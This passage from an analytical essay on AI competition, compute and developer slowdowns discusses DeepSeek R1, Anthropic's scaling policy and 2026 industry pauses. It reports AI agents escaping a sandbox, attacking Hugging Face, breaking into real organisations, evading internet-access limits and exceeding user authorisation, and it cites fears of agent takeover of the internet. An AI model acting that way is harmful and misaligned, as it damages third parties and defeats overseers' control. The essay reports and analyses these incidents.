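But there is little sign that scarce compute has slowed Chinese developers' progress relative to the leaders'. Epoch AI thinks the capability gap between American and Chinese models hasn't changed much. If Chinese developers stay seven months behind, they must be improving as fast as the Americans. The shortage has affected how far behind they are more than how fast they improve. However, Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has said that the gap may be widening.

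It is harder to tell whether Chinese developers have given up more safety work to keep up. According to The Cairo Review, some Chinese models lacked the safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse that Anthropic and similar companies prioritise. Jensen and colleagues' model would predict this if developers that are far behind cut corners to compete. But the companies may instead worry less about those dangers, or have fewer people to work on them.

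### DeepSeek's cheaper model

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released the first models of this kind. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests, using perhaps a tenth of the training compute. Nvidia's share price fell 17 percent in one day, as investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips.

R1's rivals went on to spend more. In the first week of February, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said it would invest about $75 billion in 2025, up from about $53 billion in 2024. Amazon announced plans to invest about $100 billion, up from $83 billion the year before. Worldwide spending on AI chips kept rising.

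In response to R1, Altman welcomed the new competitor on X and said that OpenAI would bring forward some releases and that compute was more important than ever. This is unusually direct evidence of racing on speed, since a developer said it would release products sooner because of a rival.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei explained that companies tend to spend more in total when training gets cheaper, because they value a more intelligent model so highly that they put the savings, and more, into training a better one. This is a larger effect than in the Tullock contest, where cheaper compute leaves spending unchanged. Amodei has an interest in this argument because his company needs investors to keep paying for compute, but Alphabet and Amazon did increase their spending.

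They might have done so anyway. Both were planning data centres before R1, and demand for AI was growing quickly. R1 lowered the cost of a good model, but it also showed that DeepSeek was much closer to the frontier than many people had thought. Altman's remark was about the competitor, so OpenAI may have hurried because its lead had shrunk rather than because compute went further.

The improvement in efficiency was probably smaller than it first seemed. Epoch AI considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated, and Astral Codex Ten found no strong evidence that Chinese developers use compute more efficiently than American ones. Investors and rivals had to react before anyone had worked out the real figures. Their reactions are evidence about what companies do when they believe they can suddenly do more with the same compute, even if that belief is partly wrong.

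### The slowdowns of 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced five slowdowns.

| Month | What the developer did | What prompted or preceded it |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28 | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests |
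| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent had got around limits on its internet access |
| September | OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised |
| November | Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model to January | No incident, according to Amodei |

In the first case, an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company moved resources to safety while it paused. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, likewise gave the reasons for the pause as security and alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend.

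Anthropic described its own pause in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In the September incident at OpenAI, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch.

Neither company gave a shortage or surplus of compute as a reason for slowing down. OpenAI was short of compute for customers that September, and a shortage can make a pause in training cheaper. Suppose a training run uses chips that could earn $10 million a day from customers. If customers are waiting, a two-week pause brings in $140 million, partly offsetting the lost progress. If every customer already has enough compute, the pause brings in nothing extra. Abundant compute could therefore make pausing less attractive, because no customers would be waiting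 to use the spare chips.

There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI writes that the September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. This suggests that OpenAI still felt pressure from its rivals but thought the danger was serious enough to pause anyway.

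Abundant compute may also have contributed to the danger that led to the pauses. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages during the evaluation that ended in the Hugging Face attack. Running so many capable agents at once takes a lot of compute. More compute could therefore lead a developer to slow down because something goes wrong sooner, which is different from how people hope abundance will ease the race.

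These pauses show that developers with large amounts of compute and close rivals sometimes slow down, but they can't show that abundant compute made slowing down more likely. The incidents happened while compute was at a record level, so nobody can tell from them whether the pauses would have been longer or shorter if chips had been scarce. Most of the evidence about motives also comes from the companies, which had reasons to appear responsible while governments were considering new rules.

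### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must introduce as its models become more dangerous, and how its willingness to pause depends on its competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

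This promise puts into company policy the argument that a lead gives a developer room to slow down. If every developer's compute doubled and their leads stayed the same, Anthropic would be no more obliged to pause than before. If the extra chips brought its rivals closer, the obligation could disappear. The promise would become more likely to apply only if the extra compute increased Anthropic's lead.

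In September, Amodei went further and called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons, neither about chip supply. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

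His plan begins with outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. They could confirm that a company was keeping its promises, including any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for the industry to agree on limits.

The proposal still relies on keeping compute scarce for some competitors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei again wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to prevent unauthorised distillation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* agrees with ChinaTalk that an American slowdown would also hold China back.

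Critics pointed out that Amodei made his proposal from a strong position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader benefits from a rule that makes it harder for others to catch up. But that benefit doesn't explain why competitors supported the idea. Altman said OpenAI would also let in evaluators, and he had already discussed a joint voluntary pause with his staff, according to Siddiqui. A few days before Amodei's essay, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, described OpenAI as wanting somebody to intervene.

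Musk agreed too, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He said companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. That would give society more time to prepare for each release, but developers could go on racing in private. His company, xAI, had also raised $20 billion to expand its infrastructure and speed up development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

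Employees have described similar pressure on developers. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports on a letter in which 1,224 people at frontier AI companies wrote that every company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down together. The signers are probably more worried than their colleagues, but their letter describes how rivals affect a company's choices, which can't be learned from release dates and spending figures.

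The American and Chinese governments were less enthusiastic. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. More plentiful chips would not weaken either objection, because both concern who ends up controlling the technology.

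Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies on September 29. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the agreement is voluntary and has no legal force. These measures could help each developer verify what the others are doing. They don't limit how fast anyone develops AI, and Gan expects no effect on speed.

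### What has happened since October

Both companies have since said more about how they want to slow down. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes him saying that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

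Anthropic was not short of money. Eleven days earlier, it had raised $81 billion in the largest public share sale by any company. Its share price rose by almost 16 percent on the day of the announcement. The rise could have had many causes, but it does not suggest that investors punished Anthropic for the delay.

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Since early 2024, a typical record-setting model has stayed on top of Epoch AI's index for seven weeks, only slightly longer than the delay. The delay is smaller relative to Anthropic's recent progress. At the doubled pace METR estimated, Anthropic could stop all development for six weeks and still make about 77 percent more progress over the year than in the year before.

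Much of Anthropic's work continued. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects went on as before. Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9. It postponed the general release of some other advanced models because they hadn't met its standards.

As with any pause, growth in compute will make up for part of the delay. If Anthropic's compute doubles every six months, it will have about 17 percent more after six weeks. A training run that would have taken 13 weeks could then take 11, so the run would end about four weeks late instead of six. Anthropic could instead use the extra compute to train a larger model.

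The main resource Anthropic moved to safety work was people. It had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from teams that train and run models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it then began moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Extra chips can run AI models that look for such problems, but Anthropic evidently thought it also needed more staff and more time.

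Anthropic also plans to test a 14-day wait before it uses a more capable new model to help build the next one, so researchers can examine the new model first. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. A fixed wait would limit racing even if compute became very cheap, because a developer can't shorten it by buying more chips.

It is unclear whether Anthropic had the significant lead that its February policy mentions. Karpf thought in September that the company was winning, but Amodei stresses how close the American developers are. The policy commits Anthropic to pausing in certain circumstances, but Anthropic can also slow down at other times. OpenAI's September pause may have made slowing down easier by reducing Anthropic's risk of falling behind, although Amodei didn't give this as a reason.

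A few hours after Amodei published his essay, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each of several capability levels. To pass the first, they would have to show that people could still monitor what their models were doing. OpenAI wants these rules to apply to everyone, so that a more careful company doesn't fall behind.

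Under limits like these, cheaper compute would let developers reach each capability level sooner, but they would then have to wait until their safeguards were ready. Such limits are difficult to apply because capability is hard to measure. OpenAI prefers to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

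Outside evaluators could help with this if developers gave them enough access. Both companies have given some evaluators access, but thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it falls short of what the companies promised, partly because developers want to protect trade secrets. Evaluators with full access could record why Anthropic starts training in January or waits longer. Amodei says Anthropic will wait if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. If it isn't satisfied but starts anyway because a rival is about to release a better model, that would be racing, however many chips it has.
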